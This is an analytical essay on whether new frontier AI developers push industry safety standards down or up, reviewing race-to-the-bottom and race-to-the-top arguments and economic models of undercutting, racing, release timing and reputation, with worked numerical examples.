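# Do new AI developers lower or raise the safety standard? Low-safety and safety-differentiated entry at the frontier

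## The two claims about entry and safety

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, reason and answer questions on almost any subject. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the best known. These companies compete on how capable, fast and cheap their models are. They also spend money and time making those models safe, and people who study the industry disagree about what happens to that spending when a new company enters.

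An incumbent is a developer that already sells leading models and has a position to defend. An entrant has recently begun to compete with incumbents or could soon do so. Entry at the frontier is expensive. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, a figure that has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive said that until recently only three to five companies, all of them American, could produce frontier models. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just joined them. Amodei also estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly fourfold each year. So a newcomer that can't afford to lead can still build and sell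 a model close to last year's best for a fraction of what that model cost to build.

Economists call a market contestable when the threat of entry alone limits how much an incumbent can raise its prices or neglect its product. An incumbent that does either risks losing customers to a new company that charges less or offers a better product. The competitive benchmark is the price, speed and performance that a developer must match to keep its customers. Whether safety is part of that benchmark depends on whether customers can see it and care about it.

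### What safety costs and who pays for it

A developer's safety cost is the money, time, and lost sales or performance that it gives up to make a model safer. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, gives an early list of these costs. A careful company pays for data curation, testing, research into social effects and sometimes technical research to make the system reliable. It may accept worse performance, for example by limiting a self-driving car's speed, or forgo a lucrative product, such as certain kinds of facial recognition. It also loses time, which matters most where being first brings lasting advantages such as trade secrets, customers who find switching a nuisance, and an early claim on scarce hardware and researchers.

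Safeguards in today's products also have drawbacks. Content filters, which check requests and answers for dangerous material, need extra computing power, as Bengio and colleagues point out. They also stop people who meant no harm. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate work for cyber misuse and slow, pause or stop a user's task. Anthropic, meanwhile, promoted its new models by promising 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. That drop could come from better-aimed filters or from looser ones, and the figure alone isn't enough to tell which. But the promise shows that refusals are enough of a commercial problem for a company to advertise reducing them.

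Staff are another cost. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had kept a team working on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, for about four years when the work had no commercial value.

A developer may earn part of this back through a safety premium, which is the extra amount buyers will pay, or the performance they will forgo, for a safer model. In the standard economics of product safety, which Askell and colleagues review, well-informed buyers avoid dangerous products or pay less for them, and a company that expects to stay in business protects its reputation. A company that could lock out all future competitors would probably have weaker market reasons to be careful, so the threat of entry can encourage safety.

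The mechanism is less reliable with AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model, just as airline passengers cannot inspect flight software. Much of the damage would also be third-party harm, meaning harm to people who neither made nor bought the model. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a recall of cars whose possible brake fault endangers pedestrians. Bengio and colleagues give the case of a model that produces intimate images of people without their consent. Even a perfectly informed buyer has little reason to pay to avoid such harm.

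### The claim that the least careful developer sets the pace

A low-safety entrant spends much less than the incumbent on testing or safeguards, or delays its releases much less. The argument that such a company lowers safety standards across the market has four steps.

1. The entrant skips most of the safety cost.
2. It can therefore release sooner, charge less or sell a model that refuses fewer requests.
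3. Customers who cannot see the missing safety work, or do not value it, compare the two products on price, speed and performance. The entrant's terms become the competitive benchmark.
4. The incumbent cuts its own safety cost to match, or it loses customers and the revenue that paid for the safety work.

Bengio and colleagues write that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", and that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. They add that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence so far on how well these work over time. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues more bluntly that companies with rigorous procedures will be slower, and that scrupulous developers who slow down give unscrupulous ones an advantage.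 *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one company cutting back its testing to deploy faster, which puts pressure on the others to do the same.

The usual name for this is a race to the bottom, a competition in which each company cuts safety because its rivals do or may. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the phrase more broadly, for any contest in which companies or countries put rapid development ahead of safety. Askell and colleagues, building on earlier work by Armstrong and others, describe a version of the narrower kind. A company that cuts safety spending raises its own expected place in the race and lowers everyone else's, so the others cut too, even if they only expect the first cut and haven't observed it. Once all have cut, the companies are in about the same positions as if none had, but they are selling riskier systems. A price war has the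 same structure, except that it benefits customers, while a race to the bottom on safety harms the public as well as the companies.

The argument holds only under certain conditions, and Askell and colleagues were open about analysing the more pessimistic scenarios. Being first has to bring an advantage, which is often small because latecomers can free-ride on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Safety work must also take money and time that could have gone into moving faster. The gap between competitors matters as well, because the further ahead the leader is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. This last condition may be the most important for entry, since it implies that a careless company changes little while it is far behind the frontier but a good deal when it is closing in. The results of economists' formal models depend largely on conditions of this kind.

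Drug companies also value speed, but they do not race to the bottom on safety in the same way. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies bear more of the consequences of their failures, which keeps competition from pushing safety below a level most people accept. AI developers faced little of this pressure in 2019.

Specialists disagree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the comment that market forces will likely push firms to release models even when they know internally that outsized harm is probable. It also includes the opposing comment that developers will want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the backlash from the public and regulators. Both can be true, because fear of backlash restrains a company more when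 people could trace the disaster to it than when the harm is diffuse.

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports the view of AI safety researchers that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. It also warns that the leading developers would still have a profit motive that works against their stated safety goals, so a lack of new entrants would not remove the pressure to compromise on safety.

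Anthropic has written the claim into its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published rules on which tests and safeguards apply as its models grow more capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others pressed on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic first used the passage in version 3.0, in February 2026, to explain why it would no longer promise certain safeguards regardless of what competitors did. The passage is an unusually direct statement of what a leading developer expects from careless competitors. But it is a forecast, since the policy says this situation has not yet arisen, and it comes from a company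 with an interest in loosening its own commitments. It also concerns an outright pause, a more extreme case than an incumbent losing some sales to a cheaper rival.

### The claim that a careful developer pulls its rivals up

A safety-differentiated entrant tries to win customers, staff or political trust by being safer than its rivals. Anthropic is the standard example. Seven people left OpenAI to found it in early 2021, and Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that they had not felt OpenAI's leadership was serious about building the technology the right way.

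Anthropic (2021), the company's earliest public text, hardly mentions how it expected to affect other developers. It announced the company's first major funding, $124 million, and described a research programme to build large AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on. Influence on competitors came up the next year in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). Daniela Amodei, the company's president, called it a "focused research bet", and Dario Amodei said that Anthropic should stay reasonably close to the state of the art without racing ahead, set a good example and encourage others to do likewise. The company would publish its safety research so that other organisations could use it.

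Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest early rationale, which is still mostly about research. It argues that a safety-minded institution has to work with frontier systems because some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic acknowledged that in doing this work it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, and it feared that rapid progress would set off competitive races. The essay comes closer to a market argument in one remark, which suggests that other developers might have a reason to invest in safety research if it were shown to make models more valuable too.

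By 2024 the market argument was public. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's profile for TIME magazine, quotes co-founder Jack Clark on the company's "essential bet" that "a safer technology makes more money". Amodei compared the industry to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In Amodei's view, the market rewarded companies for taking risks and punished responsible ones, and the aim was to change those incentives. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described the aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete".

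Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean competition in which one company's responsible practices lead rivals to match them. He says it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) presents the idea as part of the theory that led to Anthropic's founding. The company's 2021 funding announcement does not mention it, though this proves little because a funding notice is an unlikely place to set out a theory of competition. Still, Anthropic stated its research aim publicly before it described the market mechanism.

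The essay names several channels that work quite differently. The simplest is publication. Once a company publishes a safety technique, other companies can adopt it to lower their own safety costs, even without competitive pressure. Even a low-safety entrant might adopt it if it is cheap enough.

Recruitment is the channel that Amodei describes in most detail. The essay says that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that Amodei asks each of them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, it says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible because skilled AI researchers are scarce. But Amodei doesn't name a practice or a company here, and a rival can become interested in a practice without adopting it.

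Amodei says only briefly that a similar dynamic "sometimes" works through customers and the media. Fortune (2026) gives some support for the claim about customers, reporting that Anthropic's focus on safety had helped it win business among big companies. But this effect depends on customers paying a safety premium, so it extends about as far as their own interests. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its data or invent figures, but it has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. Media attention could in principle cover that gap by embarrassing a company over harm to outsiders, though Amodei does not say how strong the effect is.

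The last channel is public oversight. Amodei argues that society will oversee the technology better if developers share detailed analyses of the risks. In explaining version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped such policies would become voluntary industry standards or inform laws. A law would bind even a company that does not care about its reputation among recruits or customers, and none of the other channels can do that.

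Amodei concedes that commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is "very real", and presents the race to the top as a way to counteract it. He also concedes that a leading company has more influence on other companies' safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks a company in second or third place would still have some influence. Amodei's standard for Anthropic is that the overall risk from AI should be lower than if the company did not exist. To meet it, better practices at rival companies have to outweigh whatever Anthropic adds to the speed of the race. Some of the critics Perrigo cites think that Anthropic's frontier models increase the competitive pressure.

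Anthropic's position has also changed since it made the bet. In March 2024, three years after the company started, it released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable model available to the public at the time. Anthropic now has an incumbent's reasons to worry about careless newcomers, which helps explain how it came to make both claims.

### What each claim predicts

Both claims can be true at once, of different entrants or of different safety practices, so the useful evidence is behaviour that one claim predicts and the other doesn't. A rival can publish a safety framework without spending any more on safety, so spending and delayed releases are better evidence than documents. Timing also matters, because a developer may tighten its safeguards when a new law or a more dangerous model requires it, regardless of what its competitors do.

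| What to look at | If a low-safety entrant sets the benchmark | If a safety-differentiated entrant pulls rivals up |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' safety spending | Falls, or lags behind spending on capability, as the entrant gains customers | Rises after the entrant's practices win it staff, customers or political trust |
| Release timing | Rivals shorten testing to answer the entrant's releases | Rivals accept delays for testing, even when a competitor is about to release |
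| Safety rules | Rivals loosen their rules or make them depend on what competitors do | Rivals adopt similar rules and keep them when they become costly |
| Buyers' choices | Buyers move to the cheaper, faster or less restrictive model | Buyers pay more, or put up with more refusals, for the safer model |
| Recruits' choices | A developer's safety record makes little difference to where people work | Candidates turn down less careful developers, which then change their practices |

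## Economic models in which a less careful entrant sets the pace

Economists can use simple models to check the logic of the claim that a careless newcomer lowers everyone's safety standards, because the claim depends on costs, prices and timing. The models show what must be true for the claim to hold, and some also show when the effect disappears or reverses, but they do not measure what AI companies do.

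### An undercutting example

The following example is made up and comes from none of the papers discussed below. An incumbent sells access to a model, which costs it 8 per unit to supply before any spending on safety. A low-safety entrant would have a unit cost of 10, because it would spread its fixed costs over fewer customers. Buyers think the two models are equally good and ignore safety.

The entrant spends nothing on safety and can break even at a price of 10, which caps the incumbent's price at about 10. If the incumbent spends 1 per unit on safety, its cost rises from 8 to 9 and it still earns 1 per unit. If it spends 2, it breaks even. If it spends 3, its cost is 11, and it must either sell at a loss or charge 11 and lose its customers. The most it can spend on safety is therefore 2 per unit, which equals its original cost advantage over the entrant.

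If a law required safety work that cost each company 3 per unit, the entrant's cost would rise to 13, and the incumbent could spend up to 5 on safety. The law would require 3 of that, so the incumbent could still add up to 2 by choice. In general, the incumbent's limit is its cost advantage plus whatever the entrant spends on safety. If the entrant grew and got its basic cost down to 9, the limit would fall by 1, with or without the law.

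An entrant can have this effect without selling anything. Suppose buyers would pay up to 15. With no possible competitor, the incumbent could charge 15 and spend as much as 7 on safety. Once another company could enter at 10, the incumbent would risk drawing it in by charging more, so it has to keep its costs down. An observer would see only a single seller with modest safety spending. The threat works only if the newcomer can enter quickly and would lose little if the incumbent responds. A company cannot recover the cost of training a frontier model by leaving the market, so the threat from a complete outsider is weaker than in the example. The threat is stronger from a company that already has a model near the frontier and only needs to cut its price.

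The figure of 2 is also an upper limit, not a forecast. An incumbent that cared only about profit would spend nothing on safety in this market, with or without a threat of entry. Entry constrains an incumbent that wants to spend more on safety than its buyers reward, perhaps out of conscience or fear of regulators.

### How a careless entrant gets in

The example assumes that the entrant can build a competitive product. Many people doubt this, since incumbents have far more data and computing power. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) argues that safety obligations make it easier for newcomers to enter, because these obligations constrain the incumbent more.

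The economic model represents a language model as a linear regression, which predicts an output as a weighted sum of its inputs. This is a drastic simplification, but the regression's error falls with more data much as a language model's does. Every input has two ideal outputs, one for performance and one for safety, which partly agree. Each company labels some of its examples with the performance output and the rest with the safety output, then fits its regression to the mixture. A larger share of safety labels makes the regression safer but less useful.

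Each company chooses the mixture that performs best within its safety constraint, the level of violations above which its reputation suffers. Jagadeesan and colleagues give the incumbent a stricter constraint than the entrant because a large company's many users are more likely to discover violations and because some regulations apply only to large companies or models. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for instance, places extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users. Users then pick whichever model performs better. The market-entry threshold is the smallest number of examples that lets the entrant match the incumbent's performance.

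In the simplest case, the incumbent has unlimited data and the entrant has no safety constraint. Unlimited data removes the error that comes from knowing too little, but not the error the incumbent accepts for the sake of safety. If a fifth of the incumbent's labels have to be safety labels, its performance error is one fifth squared, or 4%, of the squared distance between the ideal model for performance and the ideal model for safety. The entrant labels everything for performance. Its error starts out higher but falls towards zero as it collects data, so with a large enough but still finite amount of data, it outperforms the incumbent.

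The threshold depends heavily on how strict the incumbent's constraint is. If only a tenth of the incumbent's labels had to be safety labels, its error would settle at 1%. The entrant would then need roughly sixty times as many examples, assuming its error falls with data at the rate seen in language models. Entry is also harder when safety and performance mostly agree, because the incumbent gives up less performance.

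In a second result, for an incumbent with finite data, Jagadeesan and colleagues use an exponent to describe how fast the entrant's data requirement grows with the incumbent's dataset. When the exponent is 1 and the incumbent collects ten times as much data, the entrant needs ten times as much too. At 0.75 the entrant needs about 5.6 times as much, and at 0 it needs no more than before. With figures taken from language models, the exponent falls from 1 to 0.75 to 0 as the incumbent's dataset grows.

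While the incumbent's dataset is small, its main problem is lack of data, and even its safety-labelled examples provide some information about performance, so the looser constraint gives the entrant no real advantage. With more data, the incumbent's model starts to fit the safety labels too closely. The company has to limit the fitting to prevent this, so each new example helps it less than it would help the entrant. Eventually the incumbent's error gets close to its floor, and more data hardly reduces it. The middle stage is fairly short, so 0.75 describes a transition more than a lasting state.

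In the last case, the entrant also faces a safety constraint, though a looser one, and the incumbent again has unlimited data. The entrant can still enter the market, but it needs much more data as the two constraints converge. The amount depends on the difference between the best performance each company could reach under its own constraint with unlimited data. Halving that difference multiplies the data the entrant needs by about 8 at first, and by about 15 once the difference is smaller (the exponents are 2.94 and 3.94, and may rise further). If the constraints were identical, no finite amount of data would be enough. A regulator that held newcomers to the incumbent's standard would therefore protect the incumbent from competition as well as the public from harm.

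The model by Jagadeesan and colleagues shows that a less careful entrant can get into the market, but not that the incumbent then cuts safety, because the incumbent's safety constraint is fixed in the model. It therefore doesn't fully support their claim that entry of this kind "leads to a race to the bottom for safety". Average safety would still fall, because customers would move to a less safe product. The incumbent would also have a motive to loosen its standard, since that raises the amount of data a newcomer needs, but the damage to its reputation would still be a deterrent. Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open whether the entrant survives. Its advantage comes partly from being too small to attract scrutiny, which would presumably change if it succeeded.

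### How the leader responds to a close rival

Race models add the step that is missing here, the leader's response. They go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared in a journal in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster.

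A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. Enmity is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 0.5. The leader can then set its safety as high as 0.4 without being undercut. To beat it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.2, which would also be its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2 to the runner-up, because the leader has a 0.4 chance of a success that the runner-up values at 0.5. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would gain by undercutting it. The leader's safety therefore equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity it equals the lead, just as the incumbent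 in the example above could spend only as much on safety as its cost advantage.

An entrant just behind the leader therefore causes the leader to give up most of its safety precautions, even though the leader still wins. Adding teams makes a close second more likely. With full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five.

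However, extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players in the laboratory also choose the unsafe option more often when they are behind.

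In Armstrong and colleagues' model, all the teams have the same values, so none is careless by nature. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes something closer to a reckless competitor. It starts from an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in which Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

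In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop a technology, and either can stop permanently at any time. The risk of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits rises as the leading firm's technology advances. While the risk is low, each firm continues regardless of what the other does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop only if the other does too. If both are rational, know that the other is rational, and see each other's decisions immediately, they both stop, though no earlier than a monopolist would.

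The outcome can change if each firm suspects that the other is a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh model this with two firms that would both be willing to stop immediately. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium still ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or race to the end, depending on what each expects. So an incumbent can be drawn into a race even if no reckless entrant exists, provided it thinks one is likely enough. A large prize can have a similar effect. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players with enough to gain from winning deploy early, however large the shared catastrophe would be.

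### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else to

Skipping tests saves time as well as money, and *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the effect of the time saved. Two identical firms each have a new AI technology that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its technology immediately, or spend the first of two periods on beta testing and then decide whether to release it. An unsafe release harms society, and the firm pays for part of the harm through liability. If a firm releases first and its technology proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters. The two technologies may also have similar risks, so that if one is unsafe, the other probably is too.

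If tests are perfect, the firms learn nothing from an early release that they couldn't learn by testing. If an untested release also loses money on average, the two firms would earn the most in total by waiting. Whether they wait depends on how that loss compares with the gain from being first.

Invented figures show how Choi and colleagues' formulas work. Each technology has a 55% chance of being unsafe, an unsafe release costs a firm as much as a safe one earns, and the first mover keeps 80% of the market. If 1 is the profit from serving the whole market safely for one period, an untested release loses 0.10 on average. When the two technologies' risks are unrelated, the gain from going first is about 0.06, too little to justify going alone. But if the rival is going to release anyway, the firms split the market and each expects to lose only 0.05, which is less than the gain, so releasing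 is worthwhile. Each firm therefore does what the other does, and Choi and colleagues attribute the worse outcome, in which both rush, to fear of missing out. When the two risks are identical, the gain from going first rises to about 0.135, and each firm rushes whatever the other does.

With perfect tests, an unsafe product never reaches the market, so a head start matters only if both products are safe. That happens more often when the two technologies are similar. Leading AI models are built in much the same way, which in this model makes a rush more likely.

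When safety tests are poor, competition can delay releases instead of speeding them up. A firm may learn most about whether its technology is safe by watching what happens when a rival releases a similar one. Each firm then has a reason to wait, and sometimes neither releases even though both would profit if they released together. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the typical problem changes from rushing to excessive waiting. In the version of the model that Choi and colleagues analyse most fully, no firm releases early when that chance is above about 73%, with or without competition. The waiting is excessive only in terms of the firms' joint profit. If an accident would do great harm to society, the public is better off when both firms wait.

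Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their firms are identical and that neither can invest in safety, so the model contains no careless entrant. Still, its formulas imply how a careful firm would respond to a rival that releases regardless of the risk. In the example with unrelated risks, the careful firm rushes too, so the careless one sets the pace. When the technologies are similar and the tests are poor, there is a range of risk in which the careful firm would release first if its rival held back, but waits if its rival releases, so a careless entrant would slow the incumbent down. This relies on the assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm, which is not true of an AI model whose weights anyone can download.

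Their policy advice also complicates the case against entry. Because the rush comes from the advantage of being first, they suggest public support for open-weight models, which gives customers cheaper alternatives and shrinks that advantage. Easier entry could therefore reduce the pressure to release early.

### Whether an extra lab speeds up the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the pressure on labs to move fast. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capabilities research. More of this research shortens the period, which leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them.

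Gan's central measure is the hurdle, meaning how much an extra month of delay must reduce the risk before a lab will accept it. Gan measures this as a reduction in the accumulated hazard, which for small risks is close to the probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, the hurdle is only 0.25%, because the one cost of delay is that profits arrive later. Among three racing labs it is about 8.3%, made up of three parts:

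- Discounting accounts for 0.25, as under the common rule.
- Another 0.50 comes from the fact that each lab counts only a third of the risk that its speed creates.
- The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for commercial leadership, since each month of delay reduces a lab's chance of winning.

In the main scenario, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%.

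To get the figure of 7.5, Gan assumed that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 75% chance of catastrophe is also a judgment, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The contest is important in all of the cases below, but how much it matters depends on the assumptions. In the main scenario, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the labs already count the full risk of their own research closes 39%. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, those figures fall to 69% and 20%.

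The most useful result on entry is the effect of changing the number of labs. The last column of the table shows the results of Gan's formula under a different assumption about risk.

| Number of labs | Hurdle when total risk is shared out among the labs | Research share of computing power | Chance of catastrophe | Hurdle when each lab brings its own risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% | 7.5% |
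| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% | 8.0% |

In the main version, a fourth lab makes every lab race harder, partly because the model assumes that total risk at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are. Each new lab therefore reduces the share of the danger that any one lab is responsible for, and each cares less about its own contribution. Gan also tries the more natural assumption that every lab brings its own risk. This removes that effect and leaves only the effect of the prize, which becomes a smaller part of what the whole industry has at stake as more labs join. The hurdle peaks at three labs and falls slightly with a fourth, so research speed need not rise with entry. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, simply because there are more places where a catastrophe could start. This objection to entry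 is different from the claim that a newcomer makes the incumbent less careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whom Gan cites, reach a less favourable result for a fixed pool of industry resources, more of which goes to speed when more firms share it.

Gan's labs are also identical, but the model shows how they react when one behaves differently. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%. This achieves 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk. Rivals follow a small change in speed only if the prize is large enough. With three labs, it must be worth more than three times what each lab otherwise has at stake, and with four, more than eight times. Below those levels, if one lab speeds up slightly, the others slow down.

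A legal minimum for safety also works less well here than in the undercutting example. If every lab had to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the racing labs would raise their research share to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

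### The assumptions behind the result

All of these models depend on safety putting a developer at a competitive disadvantage. *To regulate or not* (2019) has the plainest version, in which a safe developer pays a cost that an unsafe one avoids and also moves more slowly. Some safety work, such as a long test before release, fits this description. Other safety work may improve the product, in which case an entrant gains nothing by skipping it. Jagadeesan and colleagues give the example of a safety goal that requires a model to work well for every group of users. If one model can do that perfectly, an incumbent with unlimited data keeps all its customers no matter how closely the public watches it.

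Buyers must also be unable to see the difference in safety, or unwilling to pay for it. This lets the entrant in the undercutting example win with a price of 10. If buyers would pay a safety premium of 1 for the incumbent's model, the incumbent could spend 3 instead of 2. The assumption is doubtful for business customers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build on a model bear costs when it is unsafe, so its provider can charge them more for a safer one. Competition among those companies generally raises the provider's spending on safety. But this finding concerns competition among one developer's customers, and does not show what happens when a second developer offers them a cheaper, less safe model.

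The third assumption is that much of the damage falls on third parties. Some race models don't need this assumption. In *To regulate or not*, the risk falls on the unsafe developer itself, which may still accept it to move faster. In the undercutting example, however, the result depends on who pays for the harm. If courts made the entrant pay an average of 3 per unit for the harm it caused, its cost would rise to 13, as it did under the legal minimum. An incumbent whose safety work prevented such harm could then spend up to 5 on that work, without a regulator having to specify what it should be.

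## Economic models in which a safer entrant changes the outcome

If buyers will pay for safety, a safer newcomer may find customers. Economists' models lead to different conclusions about whether its rivals then become safer too.

### What a safety premium does to the undercutting example

In the undercutting example, an incumbent with a unit cost of 8 faced a low-safety entrant that could sell at 10, so the incumbent could spend at most 2 per unit on safety. If buyers would pay 3 more for the incumbent's model because it is safer, the incumbent could charge 13 against the entrant's 10 and spend up to 5 per unit on safety.

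The premium also changes the behaviour of a company that cares only about profit. Without a premium, it spends nothing on safety and earns 2 per unit. If safety work costing 2 is enough to earn the whole premium, doing that work raises the company's unit cost to 10, its price to 13 and its profit to 3. Work costing 4 would reduce its profit to 1, so only a company with some other reason to be careful would do it. The premium covers the first 3 of safety spending, but the last 2 still depends on the incumbent's cost advantage and its willingness to give up profit.

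Now suppose the newcomer does safety work and the incumbent does none. The newcomer's basic cost is still 10, and safety work adds 0.5. Even if the incumbent cuts its price to 8, the newcomer can charge 11 and earn 0.5 per unit. The incumbent's best reply is to do the same safety work, which raises its cost to 8.5. It can then charge slightly less than the newcomer's cost of 10.5 and keep every customer. The newcomer's entry raises the safety standard, as Amodei predicts with his race to the top, even though the newcomer ends up with no customers.

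Buyers would pay 3 for safety work that costs 0.5, so a well-informed incumbent would have done it before any newcomer appeared. A safer entrant therefore changes the outcome only if the incumbent had misjudged what buyers would pay or had some other reason to neglect a profitable improvement. The entrant contributes mostly information, because other companies learn from its sales that safety is profitable. Jack Clark's bet that safer technology makes more money implies that other developers had missed this.

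### Reputation as a bond

A company that wants to charge more for a safer product must persuade buyers that it is safer before they can check. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when buyers can trust a promise of quality that no court will enforce. In their model, managers place no value on honesty, and buyers cannot tell high quality from low before they buy. But if a seller cheats one buyer, all buyers know by the next time they shop, and none ever pays that seller the high-quality price again.

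The threat of losing buyers does not keep a seller honest if competition has pushed the price of the better product down to its cost, because the seller earns nothing extra on future sales. It therefore takes the one-time gain from cheating. Buyers foresee this and pay only the price of the lowest quality, so nobody supplies anything better. Sellers stay honest only if the price is far enough above cost that the future profits they would lose by cheating are worth more than what they would save. Economists compare these profits to a bond, a deposit that the seller forfeits by breaking its promise.

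In the undercutting example, the size of the bond can be calculated. Suppose the promised safety work costs 3 per unit and buyers learn within a year whether the company did it. A company that skips the work saves 3 per unit once but loses its later profits. At a 5% interest rate, a profit of 0.15 per unit every year is worth 3 today, so a price 0.15 above cost is enough to deter this, provided the company can't cheat on a much larger number of sales.

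Carl Shapiro's 1983 model of reputation covers the same problem for a newcomer. Buyers have no reason to trust a new company, so at first they pay it only the low-quality price. A newcomer that does the safety work anyway loses 3 per unit in the first year. The 0.15 it earns in each later year only just repays that loss, so a safety-differentiated entrant needs patient investors.

All of this depends on buyers finding out that the company skipped the work. If they had only a 1% chance of discovering it each year, the yearly profit needed to keep the company honest would rise from 0.15 to 15, more than the price of the model. Klein and Leffler note that the premium must also be higher when buyers communicate badly or forget. Customers notice wrong answers and leaked files fairly soon, but they may never notice that a developer skipped testing whether its model would help someone make a pathogen,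 because such a disaster is rare. Reputation therefore guarantees reliability much better than it guarantees protection against catastrophe, unless outside auditors or published test results reveal the missing work.

A low-safety entrant can force the price of careful work down to cost without cheating anyone, and the careful company then has less to lose by becoming careless. But Klein and Leffler found that investments with no resale value, such as spending on a brand, help to guarantee quality because the company loses them if its customers leave. Training a frontier model is an investment of this kind, so a developer may have a lot to lose even when its prices barely cover its total costs.

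### What business customers will pay for

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* considers business customers who bear the cost of an AI model's mistakes. One example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the economic model, a developer first decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates an access fee with each agency. The developer's training helps every agency. Each agency can also train the chatbot on its own data, which helps only that agency. More training reduces accidents, with diminishing returns.

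The developer tends to do less safety work than would maximize the industry's total profit, because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose work that costs the developer 6 would save ten agencies 1 each, or 10 in total. If negotiation gives the developer half of each saving, it receives 5 and does not do the work. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it more, but each negotiates separately, after the developer has decided. With twenty agencies, the developer would receive 10 and do the work.

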